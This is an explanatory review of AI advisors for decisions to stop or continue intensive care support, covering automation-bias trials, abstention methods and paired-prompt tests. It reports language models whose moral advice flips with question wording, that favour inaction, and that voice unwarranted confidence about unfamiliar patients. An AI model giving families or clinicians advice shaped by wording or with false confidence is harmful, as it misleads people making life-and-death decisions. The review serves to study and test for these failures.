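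Patients often do poorly after long treatment. *Definitions, epidemiology, and outcomes of persistent/chronic critical illness*, a review of patients who remain dependent on intensive care, estimates that 27% die in hospital and, from four studies, that 45% die within a year. In the median study, only 24% went home. Age makes the outlook worse. *Prolonged intensive care therapy in nonagenarians admitted to the intensive care unit* reports that 75% of patients in their nineties died within a year of a long stay, compared with 55% after a shorter one. The long-stay patients were probably sicker to begin with, so the extra days may not have caused the extra deaths, but a family deciding whether to continue treatment needs to know the figure.

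Survival also doesn't guarantee recovery. According to *Harming patients by provision of intensive care treatment*, only 26% of intensive care patients aged 80 or over had returned to their previous level of function after a year. The paper also discusses whether even a time-limited trial can harm people with a low chance of survival. It clearly can, so the invented example counts waiting as a harm. A value of 0.5 for that harm may be about right for a deeply unconscious patient but far too low for one who is awake and distressed.

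Treating someone against their wishes is a different kind of wrong. A competent adult who refuses a ventilator doesn't have to show that the prognosis is bad. Prince and colleagues cite research in which relatives and other surrogates, who speak for patients when they can't speak for themselves, misjudged patients' preferences in a third to a half of cases. Families also sometimes prolong treatment because of guilt, religious belief or unrealistic hope, even when the patient would have wanted to stop. Misjudgments can also lead to removing support too early, but a rule of always continuing when in doubt would prevent only those errors.

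Waiting can also remove an option. After a severe brain injury, the parts of the brain that control breathing may recover while the person remains unconscious. In the first days, withdrawing the ventilator would allow the patient to die. A few weeks later, the patient may breathe without it and survive for years in a state they would have refused. In some countries, doctors can then withdraw tube feeding, but dying takes much longer and many families find the decision harder. The Italian figures on vegetative survival suggest that the risk is greater where doctors rarely withdraw support.

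This possibility can reverse the result of the example. Suppose waiting also has a 5% chance of leaving the patient in such a state, which this patient would value at −60. The expected value of waiting falls by 3, from 2.54 to −0.46, and withdrawing now becomes the better choice. Someone else might value the same state at −10, or think it better than death, and waiting would still be right for them. An advisor that assigns the same value to unconscious survival for everyone will be wrong about many people, whatever that value is.

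Finally, beds and machines can run out. If the wait in the example kept out another patient whose chance of recovery would have been ten percentage points higher with the bed, that patient would lose 10 and the first would gain 2.54. In *Is withdrawing treatment really more problematic than withholding treatment?*, Cameron, Savulescu and Wilkinson (2020) apply the equivalence view to ventilators, which hospitals feared would run short during the COVID-19 pandemic. They add that doctors who are discouraged from withdrawing ventilators may hold them back from patients in case someone else needs them later.

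Critics think a patient who is already on a ventilator has some claim to it, as a person in a queue has to their place. They say anyone who doubts this should imagine explaining the decision to the mother of the child who is losing the ventilator. Wilkinson and colleagues' example of Theo shows why a strict first-come rule is also hard to defend. Theo is a baby who qualifies for a scarce drug because he has no other serious illness. A month later he suffers a severe brain injury and would no longer qualify. If he keeps the drug only because he already has it, another child who meets the criteria may go without.

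Whichever side is right, an advisor shouldn't quietly lower its threshold for recommending withdrawal when the unit is full. Prince and colleagues report that doctors sometimes tell families a treatment is futile when the real reason is its cost. A program that mixed bed numbers into a prognosis would also hide the real reason, and less visibly. If a hospital has to ration, it can keep that decision separate from the prognosis, so that the family can see the reason and challenge it.

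### How the balance changes with the treatment and the aim

The table shows which wrong recommendation is likely to be worse for six common decisions. It assumes that someone is watching the patient and can restart support where restarting is possible.

| Decision | Which error deserves more weight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering norepinephrine by one small step as shock resolves | Neither, by much | A nurse can reverse the step within minutes |
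| Stopping a high dose of norepinephrine at once | Premature removal | Blood pressure may collapse, and tapering costs only a few hours |
| Removing a breathing tube after a good breathing trial | Premature removal, but not enough to justify days of delay | A failure can add two weeks in intensive care, while a short wait rarely improves the odds much |
| Skipping a dialysis session when a stable patient's kidneys may be recovering | Often needless continuation | Staff can make up a missed session, and LIBERATE-D patients treated this way came off dialysis sooner |
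| Withdrawing a ventilator when the prognosis is indeterminate | Premature removal, for a limited time | Death is final and waiting may identify patients who will recover |
| Withdrawing a treatment that a competent patient has refused | Needless continuation | Continuing overrides the patient's decision, whatever the prognosis |

Two of these decisions can involve the same patient and the same machine on different days. On Monday, a woman is unconscious after a cardiac arrest, nobody knows what she would want, and the advisor has good reason to recommend continuing ventilation until Thursday. On Wednesday, her brother brings a valid advance directive refusing ventilation in this situation. Her chance of recovery hasn't changed, but waiting until Thursday would now mean another day of treatment she had refused.

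## How do clinicians and language models respond to a choice between stopping and continuing?

Even with well-chosen thresholds, an advisor will be wrong about some patients, and what happens to them depends on whether a clinician notices the error. Clinicians may miss it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People also rely too much on the absence of a warning. A nurse who trusts an alarm may look at the monitor less often, and so miss a fall in blood pressure that didn't set off the alarm.

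Both kinds of reliance can end support too early or prolong it needlessly:

| | Support ends too early | Support continues needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice | The program recommends taking out a breathing tube, and the doctor agrees without checking the patient's cough | The program recommends another week of dialysis, and nobody questions it |
| Relying on silence | A nurse lowers norepinephrine, and no alarm sounds as the blood pressure falls | The program never flags a patient who could breathe alone, so nobody arranges a breathing trial |

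Needless life support is especially hard to study when it continues after a program fails to issue an alert, because there is no event to record. A hospital would have to search for patients whom both the program and the staff had overlooked. The experiments below all gave doctors a recommendation to accept or reject, so they provide evidence about wrong advice but very little about what happens when a program gives no advice.

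### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial in Pakistan, provides the clearest evidence that wrong advice misleads doctors. All 44 doctors in the trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a chatbot's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

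Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. Using the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

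Both groups received correct advice on half of the cases. If the errors affected only the cases where they appeared, the loss on those cases was about 28 points, twice the average loss across all cases. The errors clearly still affected doctors who had taken the AI course, but without an untrained group for comparison, we can't tell whether the course helped.

The trial attributes the loss to automation bias, but doctors might have trusted the same errors just as much from a colleague or a textbook, and no group received them that way. If doctors trust machines too much, a hospital could teach them to be more sceptical of machines, but if they accept any plausible error, they need a way to check the facts independently. The trial also had no group without advice, so the 14-point difference combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice.

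The same group then tested a remedy in a randomised trial of 72 AI-trained doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Each doctor diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a warning that gave ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and rated the accuracy of each recommendation with a number and a coloured traffic light. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

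That is a useful gain, although we can't tell from the trial which part of the warning produced it. The traffic light probably helped by giving doctors a second opinion from three other models as well as reminding them to be careful. That opinion helps only when the three models don't share the error. The researchers had planted the mistakes, and other models could presumably recognise many of them. But all three models could give the same mistaken prognosis if they had learned from records in which patients who could have recovered died because life support was withdrawn, and the light would then be green despite the error.

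### Dangerous doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Intensive care doctors were much harder to mislead in an experiment at Imperial College London. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 of them in a simulated ward round with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour, saw a recommendation on a screen, and then chose again. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, and gave each doctor four safe ones and two unsafe ones. The doctors also said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation automatically.

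Doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. In the study's summary, 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure includes cases in which the doctor would have asked for a senior or second opinion instead of stopping the machine. Such a request protects the patient only if a colleague is available and disagrees with the machine. In about six of the 76 unsafe cases, the doctor would neither have stopped the machine nor asked for another opinion.

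The 29% matters as much as the 92%, because rejecting safe advice to reduce a drug that the patient no longer needs prolongs support needlessly. In a real hospital, far fewer than a third of recommendations should be dangerous. If 50 in every 1,000 were, and doctors rejected advice at the same rates, they would stop about 42 dangerous recommendations and 276 safe ones, or between six and seven safe ones for each dangerous one. Doctors would probably become less suspicious of a program that was usually right, so they would reject fewer safe recommendations but might also miss more dangerous ones.

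Several features of the experiment may have made the doctors unusually alert. They knew they were in a study, they had no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had tested the program prospectively. The unsafe doses were also extreme, much like those that Festor and colleagues had earlier penalised to make the AI Clinician safer. A recommendation to reduce a drug slightly too fast would have been harder to spot.

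Some of the unsafe advice did concern stopping. In three of the six cases, it gave the patient far too little treatment:

- A 63-year-old man had severe sepsis after surgery for a perforated colon and was on 0.34 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, a dose that had been rising. The unsafe advice was to stop the drug completely.
- A 29-year-old man with a rapidly spreading infection of the soft tissue was on 0.14 µg/kg/min, also rising. The unsafe advice was to cut it to 0.02.
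- A 50-year-old man with pneumonia had very low blood pressure and had received little fluid. The unsafe advice was to give no norepinephrine and hardly any more fluid.

In the other three cases, the unsafe advice was to give too much. The experiment included an outright stop, a near-stop and a failure to start, but the published rejection rates combine them with the overdoses. If the 76 unsafe cases were spread evenly, about 38 involved too little treatment and 38 too much. That is enough to detect a difference in rejection rates of about 25 percentage points, but not a smaller one. The patients also differed, so even a large difference might reflect how obvious the danger was in each case.

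Doctors who rejected advice were sometimes still influenced by it. After seeing an unsafe recommendation, the doctors changed their norepinephrine dose by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. The larger change is nearly the size of the hourly step in the Seoul weaning trial. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for a second opinion.

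Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. Colleagues can also lead a doctor to a worse decision. Each doctor had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the dangerous advice to accepting it.

### What the doctors looked at

An explanation should help a doctor find the fault in bad advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) examined whether it did, using eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 of the same doctors looked. The screen showed four kinds of explanation beside each recommendation, including the measurements that had most influenced the advice and the predicted effect on the risk of death.

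The doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen about 962 times in an unsafe case and 704 times in a safe one. Nearly all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation about 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones. That difference could be due to chance, and the researchers acknowledge that 19 doctors were too few to settle the question. How much doctors looked at an explanation was unrelated to how useful they said it was.

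The experiment also had a flaw. For any given patient, the explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so even a doctor who read them closely could not have told which it was. The study is evidence that alarmed doctors don't automatically turn to the explanation, but it did not test whether an accurate explanation would expose a bad recommendation.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Festor and colleagues found that doctors didn't look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice. The doctors seem to have recognised the danger mainly from the dose. The cases made this fairly easy. When the researchers tested them on other intensive care doctors, agreement with the safe and unsafe labels was 93%.

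The intensive care doctors may have caught most of the dangerous doses because errors such as a norepinephrine dose of zero for a patient in severe shock are obvious. The doctors in Pakistan may have accepted many wrong diagnoses because the diagnoses were plausible. An estimate that a comatose patient has a 3% chance of recovery would also be hard to recognise as wrong if the true figure were 15%. The simulation is therefore probably the better guide to how doctors would treat advice to stop a drug abruptly, and the diagnostic trials to how they would treat a wrong prognosis that favours withdrawal.

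### Lung specialists and the status quo

Besides omission bias, clinicians may have a status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already happening. In intensive care, both biases usually favor leaving a treatment in place, since this preserves the status quo and requires no new step.

*Omission bias and decision making in pulmonary and critical care medicine* (2005) tested whether doctors favor the status quo and whether they favor inaction. The researchers wrote pairs of case descriptions with the same medical facts, but varied which option was the status quo and which required action. They sent a randomly chosen version to each of 500 American College of Chest Physicians members, and 125 replied.

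| Decision | Chose the worse option when doing nothing was possible | Chose it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating a possible blood clot in the lung | 71% | 53% |
| Treating septic shock | 50% | 29% |

In a third case, about tube feeding, the corresponding choice barely changed (54% against 50%). The first two effects are large, but the estimates are imprecise because there were so few replies. The 18-point difference for the blood clot could plausibly be anywhere from about one point to 35. Because the versions changed both the status quo and the need for action, the study can't show which of the two mattered. Only a quarter of the specialists replied, and the patients they were asked about were hypothetical.

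None of the cases involved removing life support. If the same leaning applies there, it would usually favour continuing treatment needlessly, because a ventilator normally keeps running until someone decides otherwise. Along with sedation and staffing, it could contribute to the delays in weaning described earlier. But in a time-limited trial in which treatment ends unless someone renews it, the same leaning would favour stopping, so the direction of the bias would depend partly on how a hospital writes its orders.

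### Language models that favour inaction

Language models show a similar leaning. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and several language models. Thirteen were moral dilemmas that set the best overall result against a moral rule, and one of these asked whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). In the moral dilemmas, they usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than the human participants.

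A second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" changed places while the choice stayed the same. Unlike the people, most of the models tended to answer "no" to both wordings, which reversed their advice. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception. Both biases appeared again in a third study, which used everyday problems from Reddit.

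For a family, the bias towards "no" could be more confusing than a bias towards inaction. Suppose a daughter asks a chatbot, "Should we turn off Dad's ventilator?" while her brother separately asks the same chatbot, "Should we keep Dad on the ventilator?" A chatbot that leans towards "no" would advise her to keep the ventilator on and him to turn it off. Each sees only one answer, which may come with several paragraphs of sensible-sounding reasons.

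Cheung and colleagues traced the biases to fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a program for predicting text into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, but the version without fine-tuning and a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments had neither. This is good evidence for one family of models, though developers train their chatbots in different ways. Maier told Dolan that the study also didn't test whether biased advice changes what people decide.

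*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that focuses on inaction, using 218 moral problems written in two versions each. In the paper's example, if a model advises letting a scheduled operation go ahead but advises against arranging the same operation for the same patient when it isn't scheduled, its advice is based on the schedule rather than the medical evidence.

In one version of each problem, something will happen only if the decision-maker starts it, and in the other it will happen unless the decision-maker stops it. A model counted as showing omission bias when it answered "no" to both. The rate ranged from 6% for Gemini-2.0-Flash to 55% for Gemma-3-12B, a small model from Google. It was lower in larger models than in smaller ones from the same family. Llama's rate, for example, fell from 49% at 8 billion parameters to 11% at 70 billion. But Gemini-2.0-Flash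 answered "yes" to both versions of 23% of the problems, so it often contradicted itself by recommending action in both.

These rates don't apply to ordinary questions, because Lee and colleagues deliberately chose problems on which simulated philosophers disagreed. That choice raised the average rate of omission bias from 17%, in a random sample of their problems, to about 30%. The scoring also can't distinguish a model that prefers to do nothing from one that prefers the word "no", because "no" always means inaction. Cheung and colleagues had found both tendencies, so some of the measured omission bias may be a preference for the word "no".

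Lee and colleagues then tried four instructions for reducing the bias. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to state a moral principle before applying it to the case, lowered the average rate, but both also led to more cases of answering "yes" twice. The other two instructions made omission bias worse on average. One asked the model to imagine the reversed version of the problem before answering. The other asked for a tentative answer, then an argument against it, then a final answer. The researchers based this last instruction partly on Niwinski and Aberegg's 2026 guide to avoiding omission bias in intensive care, so a technique meant for doctors may make the bias worse in a chatbot.

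### Is it the word, the position or the verdict?

A "yes" can differ from a "no" in three ways: it affirms what the question proposes, it is a different word, and it often comes first in the list of options. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated these differences using 20 moral dilemmas, some about assisted dying, and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The models answered about 1.35 million questions. Huang asked both whether the model approved of a course of action and whether it opposed that action, swapped the order of "yes" and "no", and in other runs replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B.

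Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had the largest overall bias, −0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1. It endorsed a course of action 91 percentage points less often when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". The answer's wording accounted for −0.70 of the bias and its position for −0.21. Once neutral labels removed both effects, the model had no clear preference for affirming or rejecting.

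GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning turned off, showed almost the reverse pattern. Swapping the question barely changed its answers in the yes-or-no format (−0.08), so it would have passed an ordinary test. With neutral labels, it favoured whichever option affirmed the question, by 0.42. A hospital that tested the model with "yes" and "no", then installed it with buttons marked A and B, could therefore get different advice from what it had checked. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) had already found that changing labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's answers.

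Extra reasoning changed the mix of biases but did not reliably remove them, though Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its maximum reasoning setting. It worked better to drop the fixed options and have the models state their decisions in their own words, while a separate model recorded which course they had chosen. Recording models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored. The decisions also matched the deciding models' own numerical ratings of the two courses fairly closely (median correlation 0.87).

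None of these dilemmas quite matches the bedside decision. Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, where they asked ChatGPT and Claude whether to take a young man off a ventilator to save five COVID-19 patients. Across 12 scenarios, both models alternated between following a moral rule and seeking the best overall result. But sacrificing one patient for five others is a question of rationing, which has little bearing on whether a ventilator still benefits the patient using it.

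### A paired-prompt test

The simplest way for a hospital to test a chatbot for these biases is to ask it "Should we stop?" and "Should we continue?" about the same patient, in separate conversations. A consistent model gives opposite answers. If it answers "no" to both or "yes" to both, the wording has affected its advice.

Asking both whether to stop treatment and whether to continue it can't detect a preference for leaving things as they are. A model that always favours the default would answer "no, don't stop" and "yes, continue", as would one that had concluded from the evidence that treatment should continue. The test therefore also needs to vary what happens if no one acts. In half of the prompts, the ventilator order runs until someone cancels it, and in the other half it expires at noon unless someone renews it. The patient, the prognosis and the family's wishes stay the same, and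 the prompt presents the expiry as an administrative rule so that it doesn't suggest anyone has already agreed to stop.

| How the model answers | Runs until cancelled: "Should we stop?" | Runs until cancelled: "Should we continue?" | Expires at noon: "Should we stop?" | Expires at noon: "Should we continue?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently recommends stopping | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Consistently recommends continuing | No | Yes | No | Yes |
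| Always says "no" | No | No | No | No |
| Always follows the default | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Each row has a different pattern, so the four prompts together separate the biases. Lee and colleagues' design corresponds to only the first and last columns, where the bottom two rows are identical.

Real models will be less regular than this, so testers should repeat each prompt and count. Let *s*₁ to *s*₄ be the share of runs in which the model recommends stopping, in the order of the columns. Two sums then measure the biases:

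default effect = (*s*₃ + *s*₄) ÷ 2 − (*s*₁ + *s*₂) ÷ 2

wording effect = (*s*₁ + *s*₃) ÷ 2 − (*s*₂ + *s*₄) ÷ 2

Suppose a model recommends stopping in 10%, 50%, 40% and 80% of runs on the four questions. On average, it recommends stopping in 60% of runs when the ventilator will stop by default and 30% when it won't, so the default effect is 30 percentage points. It recommends stopping in 25% of runs when that requires a "yes" and 65% when it doesn't, so the wording effect is −40 points. Someone who asked only the first question would conclude that the model strongly favours continuing, but across all four it recommends stopping 45% of the time.

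Each prompt in the test needs a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer may stay consistent with it. Asking the model to imagine the other version isn't a substitute, since that instruction made omission bias worse on average in Lee and colleagues' study. Huang's results suggest letting the model answer in free text and having a separate reader record the decision, with one category reserved for answers that commit to neither course. If the installed product will use buttons, testers should also try them in both orders.

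A model that recommended continuing for every patient would pass a test of consistency but be useless. The test set therefore needs patients for whom the right answer is clear, such as a woman who has passed her breathing trial and has a strong cough, and a man whose valid advance directive refuses ventilation. It also needs doubtful cases, where the wording is most likely to change the answer. Testers should report liberation and withdrawal separately, because a bias towards continuing in one could otherwise cancel out a bias towards stopping in the other.

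This test complements the earlier comparison between stopping a treatment and never starting it. Both prompts in each pair describe a patient who is already on the ventilator, so the burden of switching and differences in prognosis can't explain a change in the answer.

### Is wrong advice to remove support more dangerous than wrong advice to add it?

No published experiment appears to have directly compared responses to advice to stop and advice to continue. The London simulation came closest because it included unsafe advice in both directions, but it didn't report the results for each direction separately or test both kinds of advice for the same patient. The diagnostic trials didn't involve treatment, and the survey of lung specialists didn't include a machine's advice.

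The existing results support the prediction that doctors will accept a program's wrong advice more often when it recommends continuing life support than when it recommends removal. Automation bias favours accepting either recommendation, but the preference for the status quo favours only continuing, so it gives doctors a reason to hesitate over removal. The acceptance rate for wrong advice to add a treatment probably falls in between, because adding a treatment also changes the status quo, but many clinicians find it easier than withdrawing one.

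The prediction is weaker for withdrawal after a brain injury. Doctors who have learned mostly from patients who did worse than predicted may already expect a poor outcome, and a pessimistic program would then confirm what they think. Withdrawal may also stop seeming like a change if the team and family have discussed it for days.

A chatbot's leaning could add to the problem. If the chatbot favours inaction and the doctor favours the status quo, both may recommend continuing for reasons that have nothing to do with the patient. The doctor could easily mistake the chatbot's agreement for independent confirmation. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

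The kind of error that doctors accept more often also isn't necessarily the kind that does more harm overall. If doctors accepted 30% of wrong recommendations to continue life support and 20% of wrong recommendations to remove it, but each premature removal did nine times as much harm as each wrong continuation, then an equal number of wrong recommendations of each kind would cause six times as much harm through removal.

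An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would choose patients for whom an expert panel agreed on the right decision, and randomly assign each doctor to see correct advice, wrong advice or none. The wrong advice would sometimes recommend removing needed support and sometimes recommend continuing or adding unneeded support. To test whether doctors rely on the absence of an alert, another group would use a program that normally warns them but stays silent about a patient who needs a warning. The two kinds of wrong advice would have to be equally plausible, or the result would mainly show which errors were easier to spot.

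Such a study would need to be much larger than those done so far. Distinguishing an acceptance rate of 20% from one of 30% takes about 290 independent decisions in each group, and more if each doctor judges several patients, because the same doctor's answers tend to be similar. The London simulation had 76 unsafe cases in total.

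## When should an AI advisor decline to recommend removal?

Doctors will accept some wrong advice however the program presents it, so a program can also reduce harm by giving advice less often. A program abstains when it states explicitly that it won't recommend either removing or continuing support on the present evidence. Staff learn more from this statement than from silence, because a silent program may have found nothing to report, lacked data or stopped working.

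### How a program decides to abstain

The simplest method uses two thresholds. If premature removal is nine times as bad as needless continuation, a single threshold for removal would be 90%. A program with two thresholds might instead recommend removal above 95%, recommend continuing below 80%, and abstain in between.

The table applies this to 1,000 invented patients on ventilators, assuming that the program's estimates are accurate. Of these, 300 have a 98% chance of managing without the ventilator, 200 have a 92% chance and 200 have an 85% chance. The other 300 are in three groups of 100, with chances of 70%, 40% and 10%.

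| | Single threshold, 90% | Band, 80–95% | Band, 30–95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Remove", but the patient would fail | 22 | 6 | 6 |
| "Continue", but the patient would manage | 290 | 120 | 10 |
| No recommendation | 0 | 400 | 600 |
| Share of recommendations that are wrong | 31% | 21% | 4% |

With the widest band, the program is nearly always right, but it gives no advice on 600 patients, including all the doubtful ones. Real models may gain less accuracy from abstaining. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) tested language models on medical questions with an option to abstain. Most abstained on 2–5% and were only about one percentage point more accurate on the questions they kept than on the full set. Kimi-K2.6 abstained on 41% and gained about five points, so it would probably have answered more than half of the rejected questions correctly.

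A probability band works only if the probability is reliable, and it may not be for a patient unlike any in the training data. A program can measure how far the patient's readings are from those of the most similar patients in its records, and abstain if the distance exceeds a set limit. This check can't detect a difference that nobody recorded, such as a weak cough. Language models may not make the check. Maximin Lange, who helped test them, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave unfamiliar patients the same confidence scores as textbook cases.

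Conformal prediction sets the band from past results. Developers set aside some patients with known outcomes, whom the program wasn't trained on, and score each one by subtracting the program's probability for the actual outcome from 1. If the program gave success an 80% chance, the score is 0.2 if the patient succeeded and 0.8 if the patient failed. The developers then find the score that about 90% of these patients don't exceed, say 0.7. For a new patient, the program lists every outcome with a probability of at least 30%, because those outcomes would score 0.7 or less. It lists only "success" for a patient with an 85% chance of success, but "success or failure" for one with a 55% chance, which amounts to an abstention.

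If new patients resemble those set aside, the list will include the true outcome at least 90% of the time on average. But a list containing both outcomes is always right, so the error rate among lists that name only one can be higher than 10%. If 600 of 1,000 patients get both outcomes, all 100 permitted errors could fall among the other 400, and a quarter of those patients' lists would be wrong.

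### Why an average guarantee can fail one group

The 90% is also an average over all patients. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of a skin-disease program used on a population that is 95% white and 5% Black. Its answers could include the right diagnosis for 92% of white patients but only 62% of Black patients, and still meet the 90% target overall.

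Withdrawing life support poses the greatest risk to patients who would recover. If 5% of comatose patients would recover with treatment, a program that predicts a poor outcome for everyone would meet a 95% accuracy target but be wrong about every patient who could have been saved.

Developers can calibrate for particular groups, but small groups provide little data for this. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's forecasts, restored the promised rate for most high-risk groups but not for the rarest, which had fewer than 20 patients set aside for calibration. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found that calibrating for each individual instead often gave much longer and less stable lists of possible answers. To protect patients with rare conditions, an advisor will therefore often have to abstain in more of their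 cases.

Another option is to set a separate error rate for each outcome. *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design* required 85% confidence for recovery and 75% for rapid death or persistent illness. Errors fell by 31% in patients outside the original data, partly because a prediction could list several outcomes and counted as correct if any of them was right. The actual error rates in those patients also differed from the chosen ones.

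None of these methods corrects for self-fulfilling prophecies among the patients set aside, so the program's 90% figure measures only how well it predicts recorded outcomes.

### What happens to the patient when a program abstains

When an AI advisor abstains, a patient already on a ventilator tends to stay on it, because ventilation usually continues until a doctor orders otherwise, while a patient who isn't yet on one tends to go without.

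Suppose staff always followed these defaults with the 1,000 invented patients. Under the 80–95% band, 474 patients would stay on the ventilator needlessly, compared with 290 under the single threshold, because the program no longer recommends removal for patients with a 92% chance. Premature removals would fall from 22 to 6. If each premature removal counts as much as nine needless stays, the total harm rises from 488 to 528. Widening the band to 30–95% would change nothing for the patients, since they stay on the ventilator whether the program recommends continuing or makes no recommendation.

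If the same 1,000 people were not yet on ventilators, 142 of them would go without one they needed under the 30–95% band, compared with 22 under the single threshold. The same settings could therefore cause overtreatment in intensive care and undertreatment in the emergency department.

An experiment suggests that a program's abstentions influence doctors, though doctors don't follow defaults blindly. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US clinicians to treat written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which patients could need antibiotics, diuretics, steroids or some combination. The program's predictions were wrong for some conditions. Half the clinicians saw these wrong predictions, and the others saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only those conditions and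 similar ones that clinicians judged before seeing the program.

| | No program | Wrong prediction shown | Program abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the AI abstained, clinicians avoided the overtreatment that wrong predictions caused, but they missed as many needed treatments as they did with wrong advice. They had all confirmed beforehand that abstaining expressed no opinion. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

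Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the deferral as meaning that the condition was absent. If so, the effect on removal would depend on the screen's wording. Clinicians would read a deferral beside "Ready for removal?" as a no, which favours continuing support, but the same reading beside "Still needs support?" would favour removal. If clinicians instead tended to leave treatment unchanged after a deferral, both wordings would favour continuing. The experiment included no decisions about life support, so it can't show which explanation is right.

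Passing a hard case to a clinician also doesn't guarantee a better answer. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) compared an AI agent with intensive care clinicians on 72 predictions of death within 90 days, a set chosen to include many that the agent got wrong. In 20 of the agent's 33 errors, at least two of the three clinicians were wrong too. Another opinion on the same evidence often would not have helped in those cases, though more evidence might have.

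When an AI advisor declines to make a recommendation about removal, it should therefore give a reason, list the missing evidence and set a time to look again. Models can't always be relied on to identify what is missing. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra on the same 200 descriptions of synthetic patients, some complete and some with facts removed. For each description, a model could diagnose the patient, request one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 cases, the three models did not all choose the same option.

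Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases where it already had all there was. Its diagnoses were correct 65% of the time after it received a fact it had chosen, compared with 67% after a fact chosen at random. Letting Qwen ask for information, rather than only diagnose or abstain, prevented 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses but also 43 of its 105 correct ones. Designers would do better to specify in advance which missing evidence justifies abstaining.

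### How often medical language models abstain

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) removed an important fact from medical exam questions and added an option to abstain. It tested models from the Llama 3, Phi-4, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 3, MedGemma, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, many of them small. Human reviewers then judged 49 of the altered questions. When a model abstained, it was right to do so 71% of the time, but it abstained on only 13% of the questions that called for it.

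Both percentages come only from the Qwen models and are based on seven abstentions, five of them appropriate. The reviewers thought abstention was right for 38 of the 49 questions (78%), so a model that abstained at random would have had about the same precision. The 71% precision is therefore not evidence that the models could tell when to abstain. The 13% is better supported, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 28%, but the models had been told that one option was correct and that they should make their best effort, which discourages abstaining.

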